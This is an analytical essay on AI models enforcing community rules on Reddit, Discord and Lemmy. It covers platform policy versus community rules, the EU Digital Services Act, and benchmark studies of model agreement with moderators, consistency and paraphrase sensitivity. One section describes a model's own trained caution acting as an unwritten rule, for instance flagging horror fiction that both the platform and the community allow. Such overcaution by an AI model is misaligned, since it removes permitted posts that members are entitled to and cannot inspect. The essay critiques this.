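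The argument for treating platform policy as a minimum is that communities write rules largely because they want something the company doesn't already provide. If platform policy defines "be civil", the rule means the same thing in every subreddit. The company could also change the meaning of thousands of community rules by editing its own policy, without any moderator changing a rule. Reddit's agreement requires only that community rules not conflict with Reddit's own.

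Suppose a Discord server for horror fiction has the rule "Gore allowed", and a member posts a chapter about a surgeon who removes a patient's eyes. Discord bans material depicting gore, and that wording could include a story. But Discord's *Violence and Graphic Content Policy Explainer* describes the ban as covering "real violence, gore, or animal cruelty". "Real" might modify only "violence", but it would be odd to allow a fictional murder and ban the fictional blood, so "real" more plausibly modifies all three.

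If so, the chapter doesn't breach the policy, and an enforcer that treats policy as a minimum leaves it up. One that uses policy as a guide might reason that Discord disapproves of gore, so the server's rules must allow a little blood at most, and remove the stories that members joined to read. The answer could change if the server became public, because the standard for public spaces bans graphic violence without specifying that the violence must be real. A photograph of an actual road accident, posted to help someone write a crash scene, breaks the policy whether the enforcer treats it as a minimum or a guide.

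A game guild on Discord lets its members insult each other. Discord's *Bullying, Harassment, and Threats Policy Explainer* defines harassment as "intentional actions meant to cause distress or intimidate individuals". Two players who call each other useless after every raid, then sign up together for the next one, are presumably not trying to distress anybody. An AI enforcer that treats Discord's policy as a minimum would leave their messages up. It would remove a threat or a racist attack, because Discord bans those separately and the guild can't permit them.

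Using policy as a guide gives the same answer on racist attacks, because the guild can't have meant "insults" to include something that might get its server removed. That inference is sensible, but it would be a mistake to also infer from Discord's ban on harassment that the guild meant only gentle teasing.

Under either approach, the enforcer can't decide from the message alone what to do once a player wants the insults to stop. If she has asked her friend to stop and he calls her useless again, he starts to seem intent on hurting her. The enforcer needs the earlier conversation to see this, and it needs Discord's definition rather than the guild's permission to know why it matters.

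The support group is the clearest of the three cases. It bans even mild profanity because some members find any swearing upsetting. Suppose somebody writes "my damn knee kept me up again". Reddit's eight rules don't mention swearing, and Discord asks only that public servers keep it out of their names and descriptions. If platform policy is a minimum, it doesn't conflict with the group's stricter rule, so that rule applies. An enforcer that used policy as a guide to the rule's meaning might notice that both companies are more concerned with abuse than bad language, and conclude that "no profanity" means "don't swear at people". Read that way, the rule would add almost nothing to what the platform already forbids.

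In all three cases, platform policy works better as a minimum standard than as a guide to what a community's rules mean. It has a limited use as a guide when a rule has two reasonable readings and one of them would put the community in breach of the policy. The enforcer should then choose the other reading. For example, if a community allows insults, the enforcer should assume that this doesn't include racist ones. Moderators can also adopt the platform's meaning by writing "we use Reddit's definition of harassment" in the sidebar.

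### The comparison with federal law

American law also has two layers. The Constitution makes federal law supreme, so it overrides, or pre-empts, a state law that conflicts with it. But a state law that is merely stricter often survives. In *Florida Lime & Avocado Growers v. Paul* (1963), the federal test for whether avocados were mature used picking date, size and weight, while California required at least 8% oil. The Supreme Court let California keep its rule even though some Florida avocados passed the federal test and failed the state's, partly because growers could meet both standards by leaving the fruit on the tree longer. A ban on sarcasm in a community for bereaved people is similar, because members can follow both it and the platform's policy.

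Stricter rules are sometimes overridden, though. In *Geier v. American Honda* (2000), the Court blocked a lawsuit claiming that Honda should have fitted an airbag, because federal regulators had deliberately given carmakers a choice between airbags and other restraints. A platform could create the same kind of conflict by promising all its users that they could delete their own posts whenever they liked. A community rule against deleting posts would then be stricter than the policy and still conflict with it. An enforcer therefore has to check what the company has promised to let users do as well as what it has forbidden.

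The comparison with state and federal law is limited because moderators get their authority from Reddit, which can withdraw it at will and itself settles any conflict between their rules and its policy. Congress can't simply withdraw a state's powers, and courts independent of both decide whether their laws conflict.

The comparison with federal and state law also fails on who has to enforce the higher layer. In *Printz v. United States* (1997), the Supreme Court held that Congress could not order local police chiefs to run background checks on people buying guns. For the same reason, a state can legalise cannabis and leave the federal ban to federal agents. Subreddit moderators can't leave Reddit's policy entirely to Reddit. The user agreement requires them to take appropriate action on reports they receive, which may mean removing the content or passing it to the company. Likewise, an AI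 enforcer that works for a permissive community can't ignore breaches of platform policy.

### The model's own standards

Training also gives a language model tendencies to treat certain content as offensive or dangerous, and these can act as a third layer of rules that neither the company nor the community wrote. Models that judged Wikipedia edits seemed to apply their own standards of neutrality. On the horror server, a model might flag the chapter about the surgeon because it was trained to be cautious about such scenes, even though the platform's policy and the server's rules both allow it.

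Members can look up the sidebar and the company's policy, but not the model's own disposition. Its influence is also hard to notice, because a removal will usually cite a written rule. The disposition most easily affects decisions through words that appear in both the community's rules and the platform's policy. A model's training data probably includes dozens of companies' policies on "harassment", and if nobody specifies which sense applies, the model may use a blend that no community or platform has adopted.

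A partial remedy is to let the enforcer remove a post only if it can quote the rule the post breaks and point to the offending words. The enforcer could still stretch a rule to fit a conclusion it had already reached, but a moderator could at least check the quoted rule against those words. If the enforcer classifies a post as dangerous but can't find a rule against it, it should tell a moderator and leave the post alone.

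### An order of decision

If the software asks a model "Should this post stay up?", the answer mixes platform policy, the community's rules and the model's own standards, and nobody can tell afterwards which of them decided it. The enforcer can keep them apart by answering three questions in order:

1. Does platform policy forbid the post? The enforcer applies the company's definitions and disregards any permission from the community. If the policy clearly forbids the post, the enforcer removes it or passes it to the company. If the policy is unclear, a moderator should look.
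2. Does a community rule forbid the post? Here the enforcer uses the community's sense of the words, and defers to the moderators' reading where several are reasonable. The company's definitions matter only if one of those readings would breach platform policy.
3. In whose name does the enforcer act? It records the rule it applied and the layer that rule belongs to, and tells the author where to complain.

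The second question is worth asking even when the answer to the first is yes. If the company later decides that the post didn't breach its policy, the moderators will need to know whether they have their own reason to keep it down.

The third question matters because the penalties differ. For many breaches of its content policy, Reddit gives a warning first, then a three-day suspension, then a seven-day suspension, and finally a permanent ban from the whole site. A subreddit's moderators can ban someone only from their own subreddit, and they agree not to present themselves as acting on Reddit's behalf. So a volunteer's bot may tell an author that the moderators think a post breaks Reddit's policy and have reported it, but it shouldn't declare a breach on Reddit's behalf.

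Suppose a member of the horror server posts the surgeon's chapter in three channels within a minute. The server is private, and its moderators allow gore but have a rule against spam, which they have explained as "the same thing in more than one channel".

Discord's policy doesn't forbid the post. The gore is invented, so the better reading of the policy doesn't cover it. Discord's spam rule concerns unsolicited bulk messages, and three copies of a story on a server for stories hardly amount to that. The community also allows gore, but the member has broken its rule against spam as the moderators define it. The enforcer therefore removes two copies and leaves the one in the most suitable channel.

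On the third question, the enforcer acts for the server. It tells the author that "no spam" here means one channel per story and that the server's moderators handle complaints. It doesn't report the author to Discord as a spammer, as it might have if it had confused the two senses of "spam". If it had relied on its own taste, it might have removed all three copies for the gore.

If the member had attached a photograph of real injuries, the answer to the first question would have been different. The photograph would have to be removed in Discord's interest, regardless of the server's rule on gore, and the moderators might need to report it. The text of the chapter could stay if the software could separate it from the photograph.

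### Moderators who filtered everything

Moderators may also enforce more than platform policy requires because they fear what the company will do. Reddit can warn, restrict or ban communities that repeatedly violate its sitewide rules. *The Gray Area* (Alipour, Phadke and colleagues, 2026) examined public moderation logs up to November 2022 from 24 subreddits, mostly political or controversial ones. In several cases, moderators had locked threads or removed content in bulk and said publicly that they did so to keep away "Anti-Evil Operations", an account used by Reddit's enforcement staff. In extreme cases, that account's interventions can end with Reddit closing a subreddit or replacing its moderators.

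One subreddit's bot announced that the moderators were "spam filtering all comments by default" because of the "increased aggressiveness and unpredictability" of Reddit's Anti-Evil Operations. Comments stayed hidden until a volunteer had read them. In a subreddit that gets 3,000 comments a day, checking each one for ten seconds would take more than eight hours.

In the same logs, a user complained that moderators had been deleting comments about a video, including ones that didn't identify the man in it. The user asked why the moderators hadn't simply told everyone that Reddit was threatening a ban. This is one annoyed person's account, and the moderators may have seen it differently. If it is right, members were losing comments because of platform policy and had to guess why.

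Alipour and colleagues don't count how many communities filtered everything, and subreddits that publish their logs aren't typical. Still, the episode shows how a platform's minimum requirements can expand. Moderators who can't tell what the company prohibits will remove more than it requires, including posts that both its policy and the community's own rules would have allowed.

An AI enforcer might help by flagging comments that come close to breaking platform policy, so that moderators could hold back only those. But the moderators in the logs complained that Reddit's staff were unpredictable, and a model can't make the staff more predictable by reading the policy more carefully. Reddit wouldn't have to follow the model's verdict either. Reddit would probably have to give moderators its own ruling on doubtful posts, or promise not to punish a community for an honest mistake, before they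 could stop filtering everything.

### What European law requires

In the European Union, an author's legal rights can also depend on whether an enforcer acts for the company or the community. The Digital Services Act regulates companies that carry or host other people's posts. Articles 14, 17 and 20 place their duties on the "provider", the company that runs the service (Council of the European Union, 2022).

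Article 14 requires the company to explain clearly in its terms what restrictions it imposes and how it moderates content, including any decisions made by algorithms. The company must apply those restrictions in a "diligent, objective and proportionate manner", with regard for users' fundamental rights, such as freedom of expression.

Under Article 17, if the company removes or demotes a post, or suspends an account, because it considers the content illegal or contrary to its terms, it must give the user a clear and specific statement of reasons. The statement must include the facts the company relied on, the term it applied and why the content breaks it, any use of automated means, and the ways to contest the decision. The company doesn't have to give a statement for high-volume deceptive commercial content, or to users whose contact details it doesn't have.

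Article 20 requires online platforms to let users complain electronically and free of charge for at least six months after a decision. The platform must reverse the decision if the complaint gives sufficient grounds. Qualified staff must supervise how complaints are decided, and the platform may not decide them "solely on the basis of automated means". A language model may therefore remove content but can't decide the resulting complaint alone. Small companies are exempt unless they run a very large platform.

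None of the three articles mentions volunteer moderators. Husovec (2024), in *Fair Moderation Process*, a chapter of a book on the Act, explains that the law assumes a company's employees or contractors do the moderating, unlike on Reddit and Wikipedia. On his reading, the Act covers only moderation that the provider instructs. If a community moderates itself without significant involvement from the company, its decisions fall outside the Act, and the community might not have to give a statement of reasons. But if the volunteers aren't really independent, their actions may count as the company's. This test comes from the Act's definition of content moderation, which covers activities "undertaken by providers of intermediary services".

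Husovec adds an exception for formal notices. If a woman in Lyon uses the channel the Act prescribes to notify Reddit that a post in a local subreddit is illegal, whoever handles the notice has to follow the Act. The Act probably doesn't apply if a volunteer finds the same post while reading the subreddit and removes it under the community's rule.

Reddit's sitewide rules complicate this a little because they tell users to abide by community rules. An author could therefore argue that every removal under a community rule enforces Reddit's terms, and so requires a statement of reasons under Article 17. That conclusion seems hasty. On Husovec's account, it matters who carries out the moderation, and a volunteer doesn't become Reddit's agent just because Reddit tells users to follow the volunteer's rules.

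The argument is stronger for Rules Hub. Moderators decide which of their rules it enforces and how, which suggests that the community is independent. But Reddit supplies and runs the model that interprets the rules, and decides what information the model receives. This is arguably significant involvement by the provider, especially if the moderators never review the removals. A community that runs its own bot, with its own explanation of each rule, has a better claim to be moderating independently.

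## How closely models' decisions match those of moderators

Researchers usually test whether an AI enforcer applies rules as a community's moderators do by having a model judge comments the moderators have already dealt with and counting how often the two agree. Researchers can turn this count into several different scores, and the same enforcer can look excellent on one and mediocre on another.

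### One enforcer, several scores

Suppose members of a subreddit write 10,000 comments in a week, and 300 of those comments break a rule. A model catches 90% of the 300 and wrongly flags 2% of the rest.

| | Model flags it | Model leaves it up | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Comment breaks a rule | 270 | 30 | 300 |
| Comment breaks no rule | 194 | 9,506 | 9,700 |

Accuracy is the share of all decisions that are right. Here it is 9,776 out of 10,000, or about 98%, but an enforcer that never flagged anything would score 97%.

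The model catches 90% of violations, a measure called recall. It is right about 270 of the 464 comments it flags, so its precision, the share of flagged comments that break a rule, is about 58%. If the software removed everything the model flagged, about four in ten removals would be mistakes.

The F1 score combines precision and recall into one number, which is low if either of them is low:

$$F_1 = \frac{2 \times \text{precision} \times \text{recall}}{\text{precision} + \text{recall}}$$

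The model's F1 is 0.71 for violations and 0.99 for comments that break no rule, where the correct decision is to leave the comment up. Macro-F1 is the unweighted average of the two, 0.85. The enforcer that never flags anything has 97% accuracy, but its F1 for violations is zero, so its macro-F1 is only 0.49.

Now suppose a researcher tests the same model on 10,000 comments, half of which break a rule. The model catches 4,500 violations and wrongly flags 100 other comments, so its precision is about 98%. It makes errors at the same rates as before, but the sample has fewer comments that follow the rules and could be wrongly flagged. Researchers like balanced samples because they provide plenty of violations. Moderators who read "98% precision" in such a study could still find that four in ten flags in their own queue are wrong.

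Current models show the same effect. In *Can Foundation Models Moderate Online Content?*, Majumdar, Paul and colleagues (2026) had several models apply the social network Bluesky's platform-wide policy to posts, then compared the results with their own team's judgments. In a random sample of 1,000 posts, 2.7% broke the policy, and precision was 55% for Google's Gemini 3.5 and 31% for OpenAI's GPT-5.6. In a sample of 1,000 posts to which Bluesky had already attached a moderation label, 83.7% broke the policy, and precision was 88% and 87%, respectively.

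Gemini was much worse at recognising acceptable posts in the second sample. Its scores imply that it wrongly flagged about 15 of the 973 acceptable posts in the random sample and about 110 of the 163 acceptable posts that Bluesky had labelled. Its precision still rose because violations were so common in the second sample.

### Early results

In *Watch Your Language*, Kumar, AbuHashem and Durumeric (2023) gave OpenAI's GPT-3.5 the rules of 95 subreddits and asked it to moderate comments from each. For each subreddit, they aimed to include 500 comments that moderators had removed and 500 they had left up. In the median subreddit, accuracy was 64%, precision 83% and recall 40%, so the model usually agreed with the moderators when it flagged a comment but missed most of the comments they had removed.

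Those figures imply that GPT-3.5 wrongly flagged about 8% of the comments that moderators had kept. On live Reddit, where moderators remove about one comment in twenty, the same error rates would reduce precision to about 20%. *Are Open-Weight LLMs Ready for Social Media Moderation?* (2026) says the study found that such models perform comparably to human moderators. That may be fair for r/movies, where accuracy was 82%, but not for the median subreddit.

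The worst result came from r/askscience, where GPT-3.5 found only 11% of the removed comments and Kumar and colleagues report an accuracy of 38%. Their sample probably contained more removed comments than kept ones, because the precision and recall they report would give an accuracy of about 55% on a balanced sample, slightly better than chance.

*LLM-Mod* (2024) tested GPT-3.5 on 744 posts from nine subreddits. The model correctly classified 92.3% of the 600 posts that followed the rules but only 43.1% of the 144 that broke one. It caught "what if" questions on r/AskHistorians, which bans hypotheticals, partly because the phrase makes them easy to recognize. It missed a post that presented a friend's opinion on r/changemyview, where people must argue for a view they hold themselves.

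Only 36 of the 144 violations were real posts. The researchers wrote 47 themselves and had ChatGPT draft the other 61. They chose the real ones by their own reading of the rules, because Reddit doesn't let outsiders collect removed posts. The low score on violations therefore shows that GPT-3.5 disagreed with the researchers, who may have read the rules differently from the moderators.

### Training a model on Lemmy's moderation logs

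Both of those studies prompted a general-purpose model with the rules. *Asking For It* (Samory, Pamfile and colleagues, 2026) instead trained a model on moderators' past decisions, using data from Lemmy, an open-source alternative to Reddit made up of many independently run servers. Lemmy publishes a log of moderators' actions, including the reasons they give.

The team collected 40,534 comments from 413 communities, of which moderators had removed 19,016. For each removal, they retrieved the community's rules at the time and identified the rule the moderator had cited. Moderators usually gave a rule number. For the other 20% of removals, software compared the wording of the moderator's reason with the wording of each rule. Studies of old Reddit comments often have to use today's rules instead, because earlier versions are hard to recover.

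Samory and colleagues then trained models small enough for a consumer graphics card. The best, ModQ-Select, takes a comment and the community's name, scores how well each of the community's rules fits, and picks the highest-scoring one. It reached a macro-F1 of about 0.87 in deciding whether a comment broke any rule. Its scores for individual rule categories ranged from 0.76 for formatting to 0.97 for doxxing (publishing someone's personal information).

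Those scores are well above GPT-3.5's results on Reddit, but the test was easier. ModQ-Select had trained on other decisions from the same communities. The test also left out comments that moderators had removed and later reinstated, which excluded many cases where moderators changed their minds or overruled each other.

A much simpler method also did well on Lemmy. The researchers trained a classifier for each community that used only the words in a comment and not the text of the rules. These classifiers scored between 0.68 and 0.93, depending on the category. Vocabulary alone predicts a good deal of what Lemmy's moderators remove, so a high score on Lemmy is weak evidence that a model is applying the rules.

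The word-based classifier did no better than chance on Reddit comments from an earlier dataset, published with *Detecting Community Sensitive Norm Violations in Online Conversations* (2021), while ModQ-Select still scored between 0.76 and 0.89. Part of the reason may be that the Reddit data contain only about 22 comments per community, compared with 98 for Lemmy. The word-based classifier was trained separately for each subreddit, so it had very little data to learn from, whereas ModQ-Select could apply what it had learned in one community to another.

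Samory and colleagues also held back 20 communities and 20 rules from training. All the models they tested did worse on these, although ModQ-Select usually kept its lead. A new subreddit that adopted such a model would also be missing from its training data.

### Choosing the rule that a comment breaks

An enforcer that tells members why it removed their comments has to pick the right rule as well as the right action. *PluRule* (Kachwala, Truong and colleagues, 2026) tests this using public comments in which Reddit moderators told someone which rule they had broken. It covers 13,371 violations in 1,989 subreddits and nine languages, and pairs each violation with a comment from the same discussion that drew no such reply. For every comment, a model chooses from a list of all the subreddit's rules plus "No rules broken".

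OpenAI's GPT-5.2, the strongest model Kachwala and colleagues tested, chose correctly 57.7% of the time. They conclude that it does only slightly better than the trivial strategy of always answering "No rules broken", which would score 50% because half the comments are innocent.

The comparison understates the model's ability. GPT-5.2 named the exact rule for 43% of the violations. A random pick from eight or nine options would be right about 12% of the time, and the trivial strategy would never be right. But GPT-5.2 also flagged 28% of the comments that broke no rule, which would make it unusable for automatic removal. That rate would probably be lower in ordinary traffic, because these comments came from discussions where someone else had broken a rule, and the team preferred comments with few upvotes.

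GPT-5.2's accuracy varied widely with the kind of rule. It was right in 69% of the cases about civility and 63% of those about self-promotion, but only 47% of those about providing evidence, 44% about relevance and 43% about low effort. Civility means roughly the same thing in many subreddits, while what counts as low effort depends on how much effort a subreddit's members usually make. Kumar and colleagues found that GPT-3.5 was also uneven, citing 87% of the rules that forbid something at least once, compared with 77% of those that tell members to do something. They suggest phrasing rules as prohibitions, but this may not help if the difficulty is noticing that something is missing from a post.

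Giving GPT-5.2 more context helped surprisingly little. It scored 55.0% with only the rules, the subreddit's description and the comment, and 57.7% when it also had the discussion, the original post and labels showing who had written what. Adding images did not improve the score further. Missing context may matter less than moderators' accounts of their work suggest, at least for violations that a moderator could explain by citing a rule. However, none of these versions included the commenter's history or the community's earlier decisions.

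Some of GPT-5.2's errors may be faults in the test. Kachwala and colleagues checked 100 of the labels by hand and found 96 correct, so mislabelled violations can explain only a few of the errors. Changes in the rules are harder to dismiss as a cause, because the comments date from before March 2023 and the rules from November 2025. Some comments labelled "innocent" may also be violations that no moderator saw. Moderators often remove serious offences without explanation, so the violations they answer in public are probably milder and harder to recognise than most.

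### Adding the community's earlier decisions

A human moderator who is unsure what "low effort" means can look at what colleagues have removed. Mazzoni and Failla (2026), in *Benchmarking System One Models in Online Moderation*, also gave two newer models examples to consult. For each comment in PluRule, they added the five most similar comments from the same subreddit to the input, along with the decision on each. System One models take ordinary text as input, as language models do, but return only a choice or a number.

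The first test covered the six subreddits with the most data, including r/changemyview and r/excel. Given only the written rules, the model Jev was right about 52.7% of comments. When it was also given moderators' earlier decisions, it was right about 65.1%. Nearly all the improvement came from violations, where the share it matched to the correct rule rose from 37% to 62%. It still wrongly flagged about a third of the comments that broke no rule. The other model, Laya, did slightly worse with the earlier decisions, so not every model can make use of them.

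The retrieved comments could come from any other discussion in the subreddit, so some were presumably posted after the comment Jev was judging. An enforcer on a live site can use only earlier comments. Mazzoni and Failla's second, stricter experiment drew examples only from PluRule's training data and covered nearly all the test comments. Jev's score rose by just 5 points, from 48.4% to 53.6%.

A lack of training data probably explains much of the difference. Only 861 of the 1,989 subreddits have any, so there was nothing to retrieve for the other 1,128. Moderators of a new community might get some of the benefit of retrieval by writing down a few decisions on imagined posts before they start enforcing a rule, though nobody seems to have tested this.

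Jev also returns a confidence score. In the six large subreddits, the score was at least 80% for 45% of the comments, and Jev was right on 79.5% of those. Moderators could use the score to decide which comments to check first. It wouldn't justify automatic removal, since about one in five of the high-confidence answers was wrong.

### When moderators overrule each other

All these studies count one recorded decision as the right answer, but moderators don't always agree on it. Public logs from 24 mostly political subreddits show how often moderators reverse each other. Alipour and colleagues analysed five years of these logs, covering 4.3 million approvals and removals of about 3.7 million comments and posts. Humans took 56% of these actions, and bots such as AutoModerator took the rest.

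Disputed cases, in which two or more moderators (including bots) took opposite actions, accounted for 13.5% of the actions. Alipour and colleagues describe this as one case in seven, but their figure seems to count actions, and every disputed case involves at least two actions. If so, no more than about 8% of the comments and posts were disputed.

In 87% of the disputed cases, a bot acted first and a human acted last, nearly always to approve something the bot had removed. AutoModerator removed one comment for using the word "entrenched" because a filter for a banned topic matched the letters "tren". It removed another in which someone jokingly called themselves a "europoor", a word on a list meant to catch racism. In these cases a person was correcting a crude filter, and the moderators may have agreed about what the rule meant.

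Humans made both the first and last decisions in only 7.8% of the disputed cases. This figure understates how often moderators would disagree, because the logs contain barely more actions than comments and posts, so most decisions have no recorded second opinion. When one human reversed another, the second had been a moderator for 51 days longer on average. Alipour and colleagues interpret this as experienced moderators correcting newer ones, but it could equally mean that newer moderators hesitate to overrule their seniors.

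Where moderators or bots had recorded a reason, trolling made up almost 10% of disputed cases and 5% of undisputed ones. Formatting was rarely disputed. Anyone can count the characters in a title, but deciding that someone is trolling requires guessing what they intended.

To see how models handle such cases, the researchers drew 1,000 comments from each subreddit, half of them disputed, with equal numbers ending in approval and removal. They gave six models each comment with its subreddit's name, description and rules, and treated the last logged action as the correct answer. The table shows each model's macro-F1.

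| Model | Undisputed, humans only | Disputed, with a bot | Disputed, humans only | Undisputed, with a bot |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.61 | 0.59 | 0.51 | 0.51 |
| Gemini Flash | 0.60 | 0.60 | 0.46 | 0.47 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.60 | 0.56 | 0.39 | 0.38 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 0.60 | 0.57 | 0.46 | 0.47 |
| GPT-5 Mini | 0.59 | 0.56 | 0.42 | 0.39 |
| Qwen3 32B | 0.58 | 0.56 | 0.52 | 0.51 |

Because the sample is balanced, random guessing would score about 0.5. A model that always gave the same answer would score 0.33, so models that scored below 0.5 probably chose one answer far too often. On disputes between humans, even the best models scored close to chance.

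The models weren't much better on decisions that nobody disputed. The highest score there was 0.61, so disagreement between moderators can't be the main reason for the low scores. The models didn't have the discussion around each comment or its author's history. Nearly 40% of the comments in the logs were there because moderators had put a whole thread under review. If the test included such comments, their text didn't show why moderators removed them.

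The six models were also small or cheap, dated from 2024 and 2025, and were well behind the strongest models of late 2026. A stronger model would probably do better, but GPT-5.2's modest results on PluRule suggest that capability alone won't close the gap.

The researchers also estimated how hard each case was. They trained another model on the moderators' decisions and measured how much a comment's text helped it predict the outcome:

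$$\text{PVI} = \log_2 p(\text{decision} \mid \text{comment}) - \log_2 p(\text{decision})$$

Pointwise V-information (PVI) measures how much a comment's text helps a model predict the moderators' decision. Suppose moderators removed half of all comments, including the one being scored. If the model puts the chance of removal at 80% after reading the text, the score is about 0.7. If it puts the chance at 20%, the text has made the prediction worse, and the score is about −1.3. Decisions that human moderators disputed generally scored lower than undisputed human decisions. One comment, from someone pleased that prices were recovering and "buying in my downtime at work", scored −2.4. Human moderators had disagreed about it and eventually removed it, for reasons that aren't clear from its text.

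Alipour and colleagues conclude that better models may not be enough to settle disputed cases. Their evidence supports this for an enforcer that has only the comment and the rules. It can't show how well a model would do if it were also given the thread, the commenter's history and the moderators' earlier decisions, because the difficulty scores also come from the comment's text alone.

### The limit that disagreement sets

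Even a very capable enforcer can't consistently match moderators who disagree with each other. Suppose five moderators would all agree on 90% of posts and split three to two on the rest, and one of them, chosen at random, decides each post. An enforcer does best by always siding with the majority. It will then match every decision on the easy posts and, on average, 60% of those on the divisive ones, or 96% overall. On a test that contained only the divisive posts, the best possible score would average 60%.

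To find this limit for a real community, researchers would need several moderators to judge the same posts independently. Majumdar and colleagues did this within their own team, and two members agreed closely, with a Cohen's kappa of 0.81 (0 means agreement no better than chance, and 1 means perfect agreement). But they were applying a policy of about 3,000 words. Volunteers applying a five-word rule might agree much less, and an enforcer's score is hard to interpret until researchers measure that agreement.

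A disputed case may also have no right answer. Counting the last action as correct makes sense if a senior moderator caught a mistake, but less sense if two moderators reasonably disagreed and one happened to act later. Alipour and colleagues recommend sending such cases to several moderators. *Venire* (2024) describes a system of this kind, which uses machine learning to guide panel reviews on r/ChangeMyView. Its practice examples include some fine distinctions. The moderators removed a comment expressing surprise that someone had managed to create a Reddit account, but kept one that called another person's statements "pretty misogynistic".

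### Matches for the wrong reason

Even on posts where every moderator would agree, an enforcer can reach the moderators' decision without applying the rule they used. In an example from PluRule, people on r/santamonica are arguing about a hotel development. One accuses Dell of avoiding taxes on the hotel, calls him "a right wing a-hole", and tells another commenter "You must work for Dell". The moderators applied a rule against calling people paid shills because they disagree with you. GPT-5.2 chose "Respect other redditors" instead, and its reasoning mentioned only the insult.

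The comment arguably breaks both rules, and a test that compared only removal decisions would count a match. But an enforcer that removed it for the swearing may leave up a later comment that says only "You must work for Dell." A high score on comments that break both rules would not reveal this weakness.

Models can match decisions without being given the rules. Kim and colleagues found that tables of phrase scores derived from past removals predicted moderation about as well as ChatGPT did. Mazzoni and Failla tested this more directly on sentences sorted under Facebook's 41 hate-speech policies. With all the written policies, Jev chose the right answer 29% of the time. When they replaced the policies with five similar sentences, each marked with a meaningless code instead of the policy's name, its score rose to 52.5%, slightly higher than with the same examples and the real names.

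An enforcer that works like this could serve a community well while the rules and members' habits stay the same. But after the moderators rewrote a rule, it would keep reproducing the old decisions until enough new ones had accumulated. Copying the moderators' biases and unwritten criteria would raise its agreement score.

Disagreement with moderators is ambiguous too. If the knitting forum's moderators left up a friend's link to her shop and the enforcer flagged it, the enforcer would be marked wrong for applying "No self-promotion" to everyone.

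## Whether the same rule gets the same answer each time

Suppose a gardening subreddit has the rule "no politics", and its moderators apply it to arguments about pesticide bans as well as elections. An AI enforcer reads the rule as covering only party politics. It removes every post about an election and leaves up every post about pesticides, regardless of how the post is worded or how many times the enforcer checks it. If the moderators would remove 20 of the last 100 posts, 16 about party politics and 4 about pesticide bans, the enforcer agrees with them on 96. The enforcer is perfectly consistent, but its interpretive fidelity is poor because it applies a narrower rule than the one the community made.

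Consistency is how often an enforcer gives the same answer to the same case, or to cases that differ only in irrelevant ways. A fully faithful enforcer must be consistent, though a consistent one may misread the rule the same way every time. If an enforcer removes one of two identical posts and keeps the other, one of those decisions is wrong on any reading of the rule. The person whose post was removed can complain by pointing to the one that stayed up, without knowing what the moderators meant.

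### Asking the same question twice

A setting called temperature controls how much chance affects a language model's choice of words. At temperature zero, the model should always pick the most likely word and so give the same answer to the same input, but in practice its answers can still vary. One possible cause is that providers spread requests over many machines, where tiny differences in rounding can change which word the model picks when two are almost equally likely.

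Blair-Stanek and Van Durme (2025), in *LLMs Provide Unstable Answers to Legal Questions*, measured this on 500 hard questions from US appeals cases in which the judges had split two to one. They gave three models the facts and both sides' best arguments, and asked each model 20 times per question, at temperature zero, which side should win. Claude 3.5 gave mixed answers to 10.6% of the questions, GPT-4o to 43% and Gemini 1.5 to 50.4%. A question counted as mixed if even one answer in 20 differed, so any two runs would disagree less often than these percentages. A legal expert read pairs of contradictory answers and found no unsound analysis in any of them, only differences in how the arguments were weighted.

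Those models are old, and the questions were hard enough to divide judges. In the more recent *Are LLM Safety Judges Policy-Invariant?*, Weng, Feng and Xie (2026) had five models judge whether the recorded actions of AI agents broke a written safety policy. With identical prompts at temperature zero, two runs disagreed on 0.7% of cases for Claude Haiku 4.5 and 6.8% for GPT-5.4 mini. The rate for GPT-5.6 Sol, the most capable of the five, was 6.3%, so greater capability doesn't guarantee steadier answers. Weng and colleagues chose many ambiguous cases, so the rates would probably be lower on ordinary posts.

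The results in *BELLS-O* (2026) look more reassuring, because the standard deviation of accuracy across five runs of each content-moderation system was never more than 0.74 percentage points. But accuracy can hold steady while individual verdicts change, since a post that flips from right to wrong cancels out one that flips the other way. Steady accuracy may satisfy a company that watches its overall error rate, but not a member whose post was misjudged in one run and would have been judged correctly in another.

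Software could store each verdict and reuse it for exact copies of a post. This would make the enforcer look consistent, but the stored verdict might still have been chance. It would be more useful to ask the model three times and send the post to a moderator if the answers differ. A split doesn't necessarily mean that the rule is unclear. In Blair-Stanek and Van Durme's experiment, only 24 questions drew mixed answers from all three models, and about 12 would be expected to do so by chance. Most of the instability was specific to one model.

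### Rewording the post or the rule

Members rarely post exact copies, so an enforcer also needs to treat differently worded posts alike when they mean the same thing. *Guarding the Meaning* (2025) tested six guard models, small models trained to screen content for safety, on paraphrased texts. Rewording changed the label less than 1% of the time when a model had been confident that the text was safe, but between 36% and 75% of the time, depending on the model, when it had been confident that the text was unsafe. An enforcer this inconsistent would let members repost a removed insult by rewording it slightly.

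Larger models seem much more consistent. In *How Does Thinking Mode Change LLM Moral Judgments?* (2026), five families of frontier models gave the same moral verdict on at least nine of ten pairs of paraphrases. The experiment also included ten scenarios, each written in three versions that varied a demographic detail of the people involved. Without extended reasoning, DeepSeek-V3.1's verdict depended on that detail in three scenarios and GPT-5.5's in two. With reasoning, this happened in one scenario for each model. Ten scenarios are too few for a reliable rate, but a moderation team would want to know about even one post whose removal depended on the author's sex or nationality.

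The wording of the rule can matter too. Weng and colleagues rewrote a safety policy without changing its meaning, and three annotators checked each rewrite for changes in what it required, covered or excepted. To separate the effect of wording from chance, the researchers subtracted the rate at which verdicts changed when nothing had:

$$\Delta_{\text{flip}} = P_{\text{flip}} - P_{\text{jitter}}$$

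The excess is $P_{\text{flip}}$, the share of verdicts that changed after the rewrite, minus $P_{\text{jitter}}$, the share that changed between identical runs. Moving the exceptions to a section at the front of the policy caused an excess of 6.4 percentage points for Claude Haiku 4.5 and 9.1 for DeepSeek-V3.2. Gemini 3 Flash was most sensitive to changes in sentence structure, with an excess of 10.4 points. GPT-5.6 Sol showed no excess across the equivalent rewrites. On a forum, a comparable change would be rewriting "no self-promotion, except on Fridays" as "Fridays are for self-promotion; otherwise, none".

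Weng and colleagues also changed the policy's meaning, replacing a strict version with a lenient one. Between 32% and 71% of verdicts changed, depending on the model, and all but one of the 516 changes went from "unsafe" to "safe". This change of meaning had several times the effect of any rewording, so their conclusion that models react to meaningful and meaningless changes with comparable strength is stronger than their figures support. Even so, moderators who reword the rules in their sidebar without meaning to change them may change some decisions, at least with the cheaper models that a company would probably choose for millions of posts.

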